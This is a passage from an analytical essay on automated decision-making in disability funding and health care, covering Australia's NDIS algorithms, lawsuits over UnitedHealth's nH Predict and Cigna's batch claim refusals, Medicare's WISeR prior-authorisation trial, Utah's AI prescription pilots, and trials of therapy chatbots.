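By 2023, the scheme was already using an algorithm to produce a "typical support package" for each of more than 550,000 participants, according to iTnews' *Automated NDIS assessments to stay but with "human element"*. The algorithm based the package on age, disability, level of function and what people in the same categories usually needed. Staff could modify the package if it didn't suit the person, and an official had to approve it. This resembled the arrangement in which a program only advises Irene Dale's official, although staff with many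 plans to approve might have accepted most of the suggestions.

An earlier attempt to go further had failed. The Coalition government trialled "independent assessments", in which contracted health professionals would use a tool to match each participant to one of 400 "personas", which would determine their budget. Disabled people's organisations objected that 400 types couldn't capture the variety of people's needs. The government abandoned the plan in July 2021, having never published the source code.

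In opposition, the Labor politician Bill Shorten attacked the tool as a black box. As the minister responsible in April 2023, he promised to keep using automation but said that his predecessors had gone wrong by taking "the human element out of it". Two and a half years later, a Labor government removed human discretion from home-care funding, and the Coalition began defending it. Both parties seem to value an assessor's discretion more when another party has to pay for the results. That doesn't make either side's argument wrong, but it is a reason to write any right to human intervention into law, so that a minister under pressure to save money can't remove it by revising a manual.

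A formula may suit disability budgets even less well than it suits home care. Two 25-year-olds with the same impairment need different support if one wants to live away from his parents and the other wants to stay with them, and that difference has little to do with function. Somebody has to ask what each of them wants and decide how much of it the scheme should pay for. Much will depend on whether the official who approves a computer-generated budget can still change it, as officials could in 2023.

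The government also has a wider bill on the scheme, the Securing the NDIS for Future Generations Bill 2026 (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Revised Explanatory Memorandum*). At the beginning of July 2026, Parliament had not yet passed it. A Senate committee had just issued an interim report after hearings and thousands of submissions. The World Socialist Web Site, which strongly opposes the bill, condemned the report as a whitewash in *Australia* (2026).

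## Health insurance: who may refuse treatment

Australian assessors can't change the funding level their algorithm assigns, whether they think it is too high or too low. Many American states have adopted a one-way rule for health insurers, beginning with California's Senate Bill 1120 (SB 1120). Software may approve a treatment, but only a qualified clinician may refuse it. The rule requires a human decision where a mistake could leave a patient untreated, but it depends on the clinician actually judging the case. Lawsuits against two of the largest insurers give reason to doubt that clinicians will do so.

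### How an insurer decides that care is necessary

American insurers pay only for care they accept as "medically necessary", and can refuse treatment that the patient's own doctor has ordered. They can check before treatment (called prior authorisation), during a stay in a facility, or when the bill arrives. Medicare, the federal insurance for people over 65 and disabled people, has rarely required prior authorisation, but the private companies that sell an alternative called Medicare Advantage require it routinely. They made nearly 50 million prior authorisation decisions in 2023 and refused 3.2 million requests, or about 6 per cent, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a post in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

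Suppose a woman leaves hospital after breaking her hip, and her doctor wants her to recover in a nursing home. Medicare covers the stay if she needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, "as a practical matter", can get it only as an inpatient. She doesn't qualify if a therapist could treat her at home, and whether that is practical depends on the stairs in her house and whether her husband can lift her.

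Software can check a patient's paperwork, match her treatment to her diagnosis, estimate how long similar patients usually stay, or flag cases for a clinician to examine. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing, describes the process at naviHealth, the subsidiary that manages this care for its Medicare Advantage plans. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not refuse it. A coordinator who can't tell whether a stay is necessary refers the case to one of about 122 doctors, and only a doctor may refuse it. By this account, UnitedHealth already follows the one-way rule.

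### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients or their families are suing over a naviHealth program called nH Predict. The program compares a patient with a database of about six million others to estimate how long the patient will stay in a nursing home, how much therapy they will have, how far they will recover and where they will go next.

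The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' decisions and threatened to fire employees who did not follow the estimates. They also allege that when a patient won an appeal, the company promptly issued another refusal, so people eventually gave up. UnitedHealth denies that the program has ever decided a refusal. It says coordinators use the estimates to plan for a patient's discharge, such as by ordering equipment for the home, and to help set the date of the patient's next review.

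The insurer can stop paying at a review, so a program that helps set the review date affects how often and how early a patient risks losing her care, even if the program never refuses anyone.

Managers also set a goal of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the days the program projected, according to a report by the health news site STAT that InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes. For a projected stay of 20 days, that is less than five hours. If the goal applied to an average across patients, a coordinator could keep one patient longer only by having others leave early. Either way, the program would still shape the result even if a doctor signed every refusal, because the coordinators choose which cases the doctor sees.

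#### What the court has decided

Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven claims in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). He allowed the other two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, because UnitedHealth's policy documents had told customers that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make the decisions. He also waived the requirement that patients complete a four-stage appeals process before suing, because the allegations, if true, showed that the company had made the process futile and that patients had suffered harm that later payment couldn't repair.

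The court can rule on the surviving claims without deciding whether any refusal was medically correct. A patient like Arthur Bell, whom any doctor would also have refused, could therefore have a complaint if no clinician made the decision. But the complaint depends on a promise in a contract, and a company could stop making that promise. This is a much weaker basis than a moral right to a human decision, although it has so far been more useful in court.

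In March, a magistrate judge's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to produce documents on whether it designed nH Predict to supplant doctors' decisions, what savings it expected, and how it evaluated and paid care coordinators. The company may withhold the source code and underlying data. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using a new manager, naviHealth, and nH Predict in 2019. Because the company adopted both together, the increase doesn't show which was responsible.

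No court has yet ruled on whether the program made the decisions. In August, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) called the allegation false and noted that nobody had yet given a deposition. Under the court's May *Scheduling Order* (2026), the case should be ready for trial around December 2027.

### What a 90 per cent reversal rate leaves out

The plaintiffs say that more than 90 per cent of appealed refusals were reversed. This is not the program's error rate, though many people have repeated it as one, because only about 0.2 per cent of patients are said to have appealed. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Even if every reversal corrected a real mistake, anywhere from 0.18 to 99.98 per cent of all refusals could have been wrong, since nobody checked the other 99,800.

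The figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole narrow the range only a little. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of refusals in 2023, and more than 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. Insurers therefore reversed at least 9.6 per cent of their refusals, or about 307,000. If the refusals that nobody appealed were half as likely to be wrong as those that were appealed, about 45 per cent of all refusals were wrong.

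As with the Australian requests for review, the people who appeal aren't typical, and nobody appeals against a mistaken approval. An insurer may also reverse a refusal because the doctor has sent a missing document, and the refusal may have been reasonable without it.

If UnitedHealth is right that only doctors refuse care, then the refusals reversed on appeal were its doctors' mistakes. According to the newsletter post, federal investigators found that about 95 per cent of appealed refusals of nursing-home stays ended in approval, compared with 97 per cent for requests that naviHealth handled. This small difference suggests that refusals of this type of care are often poorly founded, whoever or whatever makes them. An insurer that loses nine appeals in ten has good reason to review the refusals that nobody challenged.

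### A signature every 1.2 seconds

Nobody disputes that doctors signed the refusals at Cigna, another large insurer. Its PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was one that Cigna accepted for the test or treatment. The computer paid the claim if it was, and otherwise the claim could go to a doctor in a large batch for refusal. "We literally click and submit," a former company doctor told Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), who investigated the system for the newsroom ProPublica. They reported that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

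At 1.2 seconds each, all 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Nobody can open a file in 1.2 seconds, let alone read one. A doctor formally made each decision, but no human judged whether the patient had needed the care. Under the European guidelines on automated decisions, the doctor's signature would not count as human involvement.

Cigna told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings and automatically paid claims with the correct diagnosis codes. This is a reasonable defence of the approvals. For the refusals, Cigna could add that matching codes is clerical work, so a doctor who read the file would usually have reached the same answer. But the computer had only the codes. A doctor might have found in the notes a second diagnosis that justified the test but that the clinic had forgotten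 to enter.

The patients had usually been tested already, so a wrong refusal left them with a bill. That is less serious than losing a place in a nursing home, though an unexpected bill may make someone avoid the next test.

The people suing Cigna say that California law required it to examine claims individually (Associated Press, 2023). Dave Jones, a former state insurance commissioner, found it hard to imagine that a review lasting seconds complied, but a former Cigna official said that the company's lawyers had approved the idea. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked a federal court on 30 October 2026 to let them represent three million members. If they are right about the law, Cigna was already required to examine each claim and did not do so.

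### Why treat refusals differently?

The argument for the one-way rule is that a wrong approval costs money, while a wrong refusal can seriously harm the patient's health. As with cuts to home care, an insurer should therefore refuse treatment only when it is fairly sure the patient doesn't need it.

This is a good argument for refusing rarely, but a programmer could make software equally cautious by adjusting its cut-off. To justify requiring a clinician for refusals, we must also consider what clinicians can do. They may find a fact that the computer lacked, as Edith Moss's official could by asking about her neighbour. A patient who loses her care may also be owed an explanation by someone who understood her case, whereas few patients would feel wronged because a computer approved their treatment.

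Insurers also have a motive to refuse claims, and requiring a person to make each refusal discourages needless ones by making them more expensive. If a doctor's time costs US$180 an hour, ten minutes spent on a claim costs US$30, so an insurer has little reason to contest a US$25 blood test. Batch signing cut the time to 1.2 seconds and the cost to 6 cents, which removed both the doctor's judgment and the financial deterrent. That deterrent offers little protection when care costs thousands of dollars, as weeks in a nursing home do, so those patients depend on the quality of the judgment.

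State law may not apply to those patients. Tunheim dismissed the claims under three states' insurance statutes, which required reasonable standards for evaluating each insurance claim promptly and individually. He ruled that federal law already governs how Medicare Advantage insurers make these decisions and displaces state rules on the same subject. Federal law would probably also displace a state law allowing only clinicians to refuse care, at least if other courts read the federal law as he did. The older people in the nH Predict case would then have to rely on federal rules, which require the insurer to consider a patient's medical history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes.

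The rule is also harder to apply to a length of stay than to a single procedure such as a knee operation. If a doctor requests 30 days of rehabilitation and the software approves 14, the insurer can call this an approval with a review to follow, but the patient may reasonably call it a refusal of 16 days. A law that doesn't cover partial approvals would let software do much of the refusing by approving only part of a stay at a time.

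### The people who pay for approvals

Insurers object that paying for unneeded care raises premiums for everyone in a plan, and that some people may then go without insurance and risk their health. UnitedHealth points out in its filing that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control costs, and that the federal agency in charge regards checks on necessity as an important way to reduce inappropriate care. Unneeded treatment can also injure the patient. A spinal injection, for example, carries some risk even when it has no benefit.

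UnitedHealth is now also being sued by Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren and four other employers, who accuse it of improperly approving claims (Emerson, 2026, *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*). These employers pay for their workers' care themselves and hire UnitedHealth to handle the claims. They allege that it regularly approved bogus claims, worth millions of dollars in all, and took undisclosed fees that arose from the approvals (Brewer, 2026, *Employers Say United Health Double Dealt With Claims*).

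Both sets of allegations are unproven, but both could be true. A Medicare Advantage insurer receives fixed payments for each member, so it gains when it refuses care. If the employers are right, UnitedHealth gained when it approved claims paid with their money. A rule requiring clinicians to check only refusals would protect the Medicare Advantage patients, but not the employers or the workers whose wages and premiums help pay for the plan.

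The one-way rule still lets an insurer check approvals, and it probably should check some, because anyone who learns which codes the software always pays can submit those codes. Speed is the strongest reason not to have a clinician check them all, since a patient whose request is plainly justified gains nothing by waiting for a doctor to agree. Prior authorisation is also expensive. Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model* reports that, by some estimates, it costs American health care as much as US$25 billion a year in administration and other expenses.

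### Medicare's own trial

In January 2026, the federal government began to test the one-way rule in traditional Medicare. In six states, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, requires preapproval for 13 kinds of treatment, including spinal steroid injections, certain knee operations and skin substitutes for wounds. Doctors who don't request preapproval face a review before Medicare pays them. Six technology companies use AI to compare requests with Medicare's existing rules, but only licensed clinicians may recommend refusing payment, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

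Medicare had strong reason to act. Its average spending per skin-substitute service rose from about US$2,300 in 2019 to US$21,200 in 2024, and skin substitutes made up 83 per cent of its spending on all the treatments in the trial. But part of the problem is price, and Medicare could pay less for the product without asking whether any particular patient needs it.

The trial has a serious flaw in how it pays the companies. According to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026), they receive a share of the savings from care that Medicare doesn't pay for. The clinician who must approve or refuse a request therefore works for a company that earns more when she refuses. The same article reports that the government says it will penalise the companies for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates, but a penalty based on appeals is a weak check if few people appeal.

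The first results came out in October. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the change in the six states between 2024–25 and the first half of 2026 with the change everywhere else, to account for any nationwide trend. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent and the other treatments by 19.5 per cent. Neprash said they couldn't yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary".

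The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the AI, because doctors in the six states hadn't needed permission before. The number of treatments might have fallen as much if clerks had handled the requests without it. To learn whether the software helps or harms, Medicare would have to compare it with prior authorisation by people alone.

#### Neither approved nor refused

Some of the fall may have come from patients who were never refused treatment. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle rancher in Oklahoma who had driven two and a half hours each quarter for a spinal injection. This year he made the trip and learned that he needed preapproval, then made it again for the injection. When his clinic asked him to come a third time to fill in a form about how he felt, he didn't go.

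Software that may only approve requests can still leave them waiting, and a law about who may refuse treatment can't help a patient in that position. Cohere Health, which runs the trial in Texas, says its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals". Doctors there got about 62 per cent of requests approved at the first attempt, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. For the rest, they had to send more information, wait or give up. For someone in pain, two months without an answer is much like a refusal, except that there is no decision to appeal against.

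Some of this was due to a hurried launch. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* cites government records showing that within three months, officials had asked at least four of the six companies to explain or correct problems such as late replies and technical failures. In June, a House of Representatives committee voted to cut off the trial's funding, according to National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026), though that vote alone could not end the trial. Automatically approving requests that go unanswered past a deadline would deal with the delay directly. It would also let through some unneeded care, but the one-way rule already treats that as the lesser error.

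### A judgment or a signature

The 2024 Senate investigation accused Medicare Advantage insurers of "substituting judgment about medical necessity with a calculation about financial gain". Weizenbaum similarly contrasted judgment with calculation, but people can make this kind of calculation without a computer. A coordinator does so when sending a patient home on day 20 to meet a target, as does a doctor who signs a batch of refusals to clear the queue. Requiring a clinician ensures that someone capable of judgment takes part, but not that they exercise it.

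Regulators can detect the worst cases because computers record how long a reviewer keeps a file open. Nobody can judge claims in an average of 1.2 seconds each. But automation bias could still lead a doctor who spends ten minutes reading the whole file to accept the software's suggestion without judging it. Requiring her to write down a fact about the patient that justifies the refusal would help. Before writing that the woman with the broken hip can have therapy at home, for example, the doctor should find out about the stairs. She should also be free to approve the stay without missing a target, so the naviHealth staff evaluations that the plaintiffs requested may matter more than the program's code.

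Proper review of refusals would be relatively inexpensive. Spending ten minutes of a doctor's time on each of the 3.2 million refusals in 2023 would have taken about 533,000 hours, the work of roughly 300 full-time doctors. At US$180 an hour, it would have cost US$96 million, or about US$2 for each of the nearly 50 million decisions. Difficult cases would need more than ten minutes, but some refusals already get that much attention, and insurers would probably drop other refusals once they had to pay someone to read the file.

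## Diagnosis, prescribing and therapy without a clinician

A law that lets only clinicians deny treatment assumes that they judge a patient's case better than software does. For some medical tasks, software may now do as well or better. Anyone who still wants a clinician for those tasks has to explain what a patient loses when a machine gives her the right answer. If the loss involves understanding and respect, it should be small for tasks that need little judgment and greater for those that need more.

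### Reading a photograph of the eye

Diabetes can damage the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that senses light, and treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a program called IDx-DR to detect this damage without a clinician looking at the images of the eye. It was the first diagnostic AI in any field of medicine to work this way.

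The study behind the decision is *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). Abràmoff founded the company that makes the program. Ten primary care sites enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease. After four hours' training, clinic staff photographed each person's eyes, and the program reported whether any damage was more than mild. Expert photographers also took wider images, and specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them.

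The researchers could compare the two results for 819 people. The specialists found more than mild damage in 198 of them, and the program detected 173 of these, including everyone with the most severe form. It cleared 556 of the other 621. After statistical adjustment, it detected 87.2 per cent of people with more than mild damage and cleared 90.7 per cent of the others. The minimums set in advance were 85 and 82.5 per cent. In three earlier studies, ophthalmologists had detected 33, 34 and 73 per cent of cases by the same standard.

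The program's main advantage may be that more patients get tested. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. Suppose that 200 people in 1,000 have the disease and 45 per cent of them see an ophthalmologist, who detects 73 per cent of cases. Ophthalmologists would then find 66 people with the disease. If all 1,000 had the automated test at their usual clinic, it would find 174, but it would also send 74 healthy people to a specialist unnecessarily. If only half of the 174 went on to see the specialist, that would still be 87 people. In a randomised trial cited in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, the autonomous test raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100 per cent, which supports the assumption that everyone would take the test.

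The program isn't designed to detect other eye problems, such as glaucoma. Eleven people in the pivotal trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the program flagged only five of them. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two people in the trial may have had glaucoma and gone without a referral. An ophthalmologist might have mentioned it. This is a real disadvantage, but only for patients who would otherwise have seen an ophthalmologist.

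The arguments from respect are weak here, because whether a patient's retina is damaged doesn't depend on her life or her wishes. If the program finds damage, she sees a specialist before anyone treats her. Responsibility is also unusually clear, because the manufacturer accepts liability by contract in place of the clinicians. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement innovative but exceptional. It resembles the promise that some philosophers have suggested to close responsibility gaps. The manufacturer is well placed to make such a promise because it can correct or withdraw the program.

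### Renewing a prescription

A prescription renewal looks almost as mechanical. The patient already takes the drug, a doctor chose it, and someone has to approve another 90 days' supply. Since the winter of 2025–26, Utah has been testing whether software from a company called Doctronic can approve renewals. State and federal laws don't technically allow it, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions* (2026), but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

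The software checks the patient's identity and prescription history, asks clinical questions and, if the answers raise no concern, recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It covers about 190 common drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and it must pass uncertain cases to a doctor. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the fee at launch was US$4.

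In the pilot's first phase, a doctor has to authorise every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, although news reports often described the pilot as prescribing without a doctor. The company was still in that phase seven months after the partnership began. In the second phase, the software can send renewals directly to the pharmacist while doctors check a 10 per cent sample. The state originally allowed the second phase to start after 250 prescriptions in total. It now requires 250 within each group of drugs, plus its own approval, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

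Even 250 cases is a small sample for judging how often rare mistakes happen. If a program makes a serious mistake with probability *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* cases without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 250 cases, that chance is still 5 per cent when *p* is 1.2 per cent. A perfect record over 250 renewals is therefore compatible with a rate of about 120 serious mistakes per 10,000 renewals. Serious mistakes would have to be very rare for a doctor's absence to make no difference to safety.

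#### What the first results measured

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the results of the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97 per cent of cases at least one of them found the renewal appropriate. Doctors thought that 31 per cent of the cases the software declined to renew didn't need a doctor's attention.

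For every 1,000 requests, then, the software would recommend about 720 renewals, including about 22 that neither doctor would support. It would hold back 280, about 87 of them needlessly. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would help patients waiting for a safe drug, but it would probably also let through more renewals that doctors question.

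The doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. They also judged each renewal on the information the software had collected. Edith Moss's official could improve on the program because she could ask about the neighbour. A doctor who reads only the software's notes can't ask such questions, so her agreement shows that the software drew a reasonable conclusion from the answers it received, but is little evidence that it asked the right questions.

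Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, said in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician then has to work out whether the drug is causing it. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that doctors also let prescriptions expire so that patients will come in and have other problems checked. Utah has partly dealt with this by limiting how many times a patient can renew a drug without seeing a clinician.

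The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that Doctronic uses only a "fill record", whereas a full medical record is a "clinical narrative". A fill record may not show that a patient's kidneys are failing or that a hospital has stopped the drug. The memorandum also acknowledges that such gaps matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats.

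But the memorandum compares the software with ordinary practice, which is often poor. A covering doctor may approve a queue of renewal requests with little attention to each one. Pharmacists in most states may supply some refills from the dispensing history alone. The objection that the software knows too little also applies to these doctors and pharmacists, although a pharmacist may remember the customer.

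#### Whose name is on the prescription

Doctronic's terms of service once stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped claims at US$200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The state objected that the company was exercising clinical judgment and should answer for it. The state now bars companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability and requires them to self-insure or carry malpractice insurance that covers the software. It also requires a licensed doctor's name on every prescription.

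In the first phase, the doctor has read the case and can refuse the renewal. In later phases, she may never see it. If the software then renews a blood thinner for a man with an internal bleed, the bottle will carry the name of a doctor who didn't know about him. She would be in Elish's moral crumple zone unless she has real control over the protocol and can stop the program when the samples worry her. The insurance is valuable because it ensures the man can get compensation, but it doesn't give anyone the chance to prevent the bleed.

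#### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah's Medical Licensing Board had not been consulted about the pilot, and in April 2026 it called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused, though it later dropped two drugs from the pilot. In June, John Whyte of the American Medical Association asked whether prescriptions were only the start and diagnostic tests would be next, according to Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026).

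By October, Utah had authorised software from Nolla Health to diagnose mild and moderate acne and choose a first prescription for it. The software scores photographs of the face and selects one of eight creams or gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a doctor checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions beforehand and the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10 per cent once a month. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that supervision can be reduced only if the software reaches 95 per cent agreement with the doctors and misses no case that needed immediate referral to a doctor.

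Whyte was right that renewals would lead to something else. But the next step, an acne cream, was not necessarily a mistake, because its usual side effects are redness and peeling, and the patient can stop using it. Utah's stated rule is to demand more evidence as the possible harm becomes greater and harder to undo. That is a sensible way to decide about safety, but it leaves out how much a task depends on a relationship between two people, which matters much more in therapy.

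### Therapy from a program

No trial had tested Kenneth Colby's proposal for computer therapy when Weizenbaum attacked it. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz and colleagues, 2025), from Dartmouth College, reports the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI, which composes its own replies. The researchers used social media advertisements to recruit 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly gave 106 of them access to the chatbot, Therabot, and put the other 104 on a waiting list. For four weeks, Therabot prompted its users every day to talk to it.

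The chatbot's users improved more than the people on the waiting list in all three groups. Among those with depression, scores on a 27-point questionnaire fell by an average of 6.1 points in four weeks, compared with 2.6 points on the waiting list. Many patients would notice a difference of 3.5 points. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) adds that users reported they could trust the program and communicate with it about as well as with a mental health professional.

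Comparing Therabot with a waiting list can make it look more effective than it is, because people on the list know they are getting nothing, and some may feel worse for it, while people with a new program expect to improve. The trial can't show whether Therabot works better than a self-help book, which was Lederberg's comparison in 1976, or as well as a therapist. Clinicians were also still involved. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply.

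Liana Spytska (2025) compared a chatbot with human therapists in a trial of 104 women with anxiety disorders in Ukrainian war zones. Half used the chatbot, called Friend, every day, and half saw a psychotherapist for an hour three times a week. Anxiety fell by 30 to 35 per cent with the chatbot and by 45 to 50 per cent with the therapist, depending on the questionnaire. Few health services offer three hours of therapy a week, though, and a program that produces two-thirds of the benefit could reach many people who would otherwise get none.

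#### Weizenbaum's objection after the trials

Weizenbaum predicted that patients in computer therapy would come to see themselves as objects. Neither trial tested this directly, but people who saw themselves that way would be unlikely to report trust and fewer symptoms. The results therefore count somewhat against his prediction, at least over a few weeks.

He also thought it wrong in principle to let a computer take over a function that involves respect, understanding and love. He might have found the Dartmouth trial's finding about trust the most alarming, because it suggests that patients can form something like a therapeutic bond with a program that doesn't care what happens to them. A defender of the program can reply that the participants knew they were talking to software and found it useful anyway. It would be hard to justify to them the claim that their improvement rested on unacceptable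 grounds.

The reply is strong for some kinds of therapy and weak for others. Arthur Bell might use a program to notice that he stays in bed on bad mornings and to plan a walk for ten o'clock. A workbook could do much the same, and nobody thinks a workbook wrongs him. But Arthur is grieving in a quiet house, and if he needs another person to know how he is, the program can't provide that, however sympathetic its wording. It might even help him enough that nobody thinks to send a visitor, which would still count as a success in a trial that measured only his depression score.

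#### Illinois bans what Utah regulates

In August 2025, Illinois prohibited anyone from offering therapy by AI. Licensed professionals may still use software for notes and other administrative work, but it may not make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. The penalty is up to US$10,000 per violation. Utah passed a law earlier that year that allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and limits what they may do with personal information.

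Illinois lawmakers had good reasons for caution. Someone in crisis is badly placed to judge the quality of advice, and a company that earns more when people keep talking has little reason to tell them they are well. The ban also guarantees that a licensed person is responsible for the treatment. But it would still apply to a chatbot that had passed every trial McCarthy could have asked for, and only an argument like Weizenbaum's for a permanent bar would justify that. If the legislators' main concern was safety, an exemption for programs with proven benefits would have addressed it.

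The ban may also restrict the wrong products. It seems to allow general-purpose chatbots as long as nobody offers them as therapy, and people confide in those chatbots just as they confided in ELIZA. A lonely man in Chicago could then discuss his despair with a program that nobody has tested for that purpose, but not with one that has been through a clinical trial.

Utah has allowed software from the company Legion Health to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. The software must pass the patient to a clinician at once if it detects suicidal thoughts or signs of mania, or if the patient asks for a human review, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. A therapy program could work under the same conditions, but they depend on the software recognising a crisis that the patient may be hiding.

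### Choosing for a patient who cannot speak

Suppose Irene Dale has a severe stroke and can't communicate. Her doctors need to know whether she would want a ventilator, which might keep her alive for months with little chance of recovery. If a patient has left no instructions, doctors usually ask a relative to choose what the patient would have chosen.

Relatives often misjudge what a patient would want. David Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) combined 16 studies in which patients stated their wishes about imagined illnesses and the people who would decide for them tried to guess the answers. The guesses were right 68 per cent of the time. Annette Rid and David Wendler therefore proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014, which would use surveys to estimate what someone with the patient's characteristics would want. Brian Earp and colleagues (2024) suggested a more personal version, in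 which a language model would learn from the patient's own emails, posts and medical records.

A predictor that is right more often than a patient's relatives could still be more dangerous. Imagine 100 women in Irene's position, of whom 75 would refuse the ventilator and 25 would want it. A predictor given only these proportions would advise refusal for all 100, so the 25 who wanted to live would go without the ventilator. Relatives who were right 68 per cent of the time in both groups would make 32 mistakes. They would refuse the ventilator for eight women who wanted it and accept it for 24 who didn't. On these figures, the relatives do less harm if a wrong refusal is at least one and a half times as bad as a wrong treatment, which seems likely, because doctors can switch a ventilator off later. The predictor's designers could reduce the danger by having it advise refusal only when nearly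 everyone like the patient would refuse.

Some philosophers object that no level of accuracy would be enough, because predicting what Irene would choose isn't the same as deciding on her behalf. If she would have refused the ventilator, she would have had a reason, such as her dread of depending on strangers. A predictor based on surveys reaches the same answer because other women of 82 gave it, much like the laptop owner in Huq's example, who believes that the screen is blue because it usually is. Irene's daughter can ask what her mother cared about and try to reason as she would have.

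The objection assumes that the daughter reasons this way. But Irene's daughter wanted her to move to a nursing home when Irene preferred to risk the stairs, so she may now follow her own wishes instead of her mother's. Making the decision may also distress her. A 2011 review by Wendler and Rid found that at least a third of people who make such decisions experience an emotional burden afterwards, often for months or years. Telling the daughter that most women like her mother would refuse could correct her guess and ease her guilt.

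Rid and Wendler's proposal is most convincing when the prediction informs the daughter and she remains free to reject it. A right to contest the result helps least in this use, because Irene can't complain, nobody can later ask her whether the prediction was right, and a mistake that leads to her death is permanent. Irene herself would be the best person to authorize relying on the prediction more heavily. If she had written last year that she trusted the predictor more than her daughter, following it would respect her decision.

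### What patients say they want

Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2018) found in nine studies that people dislike machines making moral decisions, including medical ones. They disliked this even when the decision turned out well. People objected because they thought machines could not fully think or feel, and they minded less when the machine only advised a person.

Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge (2019) found that people also resist medical AI because they expect it to overlook what is unusual about them. In one study, they offered students a free stress assessment. About 40 per cent signed up when a doctor would make the diagnosis, but only about 26 per cent did when a computer would, even though the students read that both were equally accurate. The resistance faded when the researchers described the care as tailored to the individual.

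The two findings support different positions. Longoni and her colleagues' participants worried that they were exceptions, like Edith, and might accept a program that took better account of what they told it. That might not satisfy Bigman and Gray's participants, who wanted the decision to be made by something with a mind.

Felix Busch and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 14,000 hospital patients in 43 countries. More than half had a favourable view of AI in health care, yet about 73 per cent wanted a doctor to lead the decision, even if that made the result slightly less accurate. This is a difficulty for the view that patients are owed the most accurate decision. It is less certain what these patients would choose with a real diagnosis at stake. They answered in 2023, before many of them had used such software, and in hospitals, where doctors were available.

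Patients' behaviour in Utah points the other way. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, said that repeat use was "off the charts" and that many patients came back almost immediately to renew a second drug. He has an interest in saying so, and his customers were willing to try the software. But they had something at stake, and a cheap renewal at midnight may have mattered more to them than who approved it.

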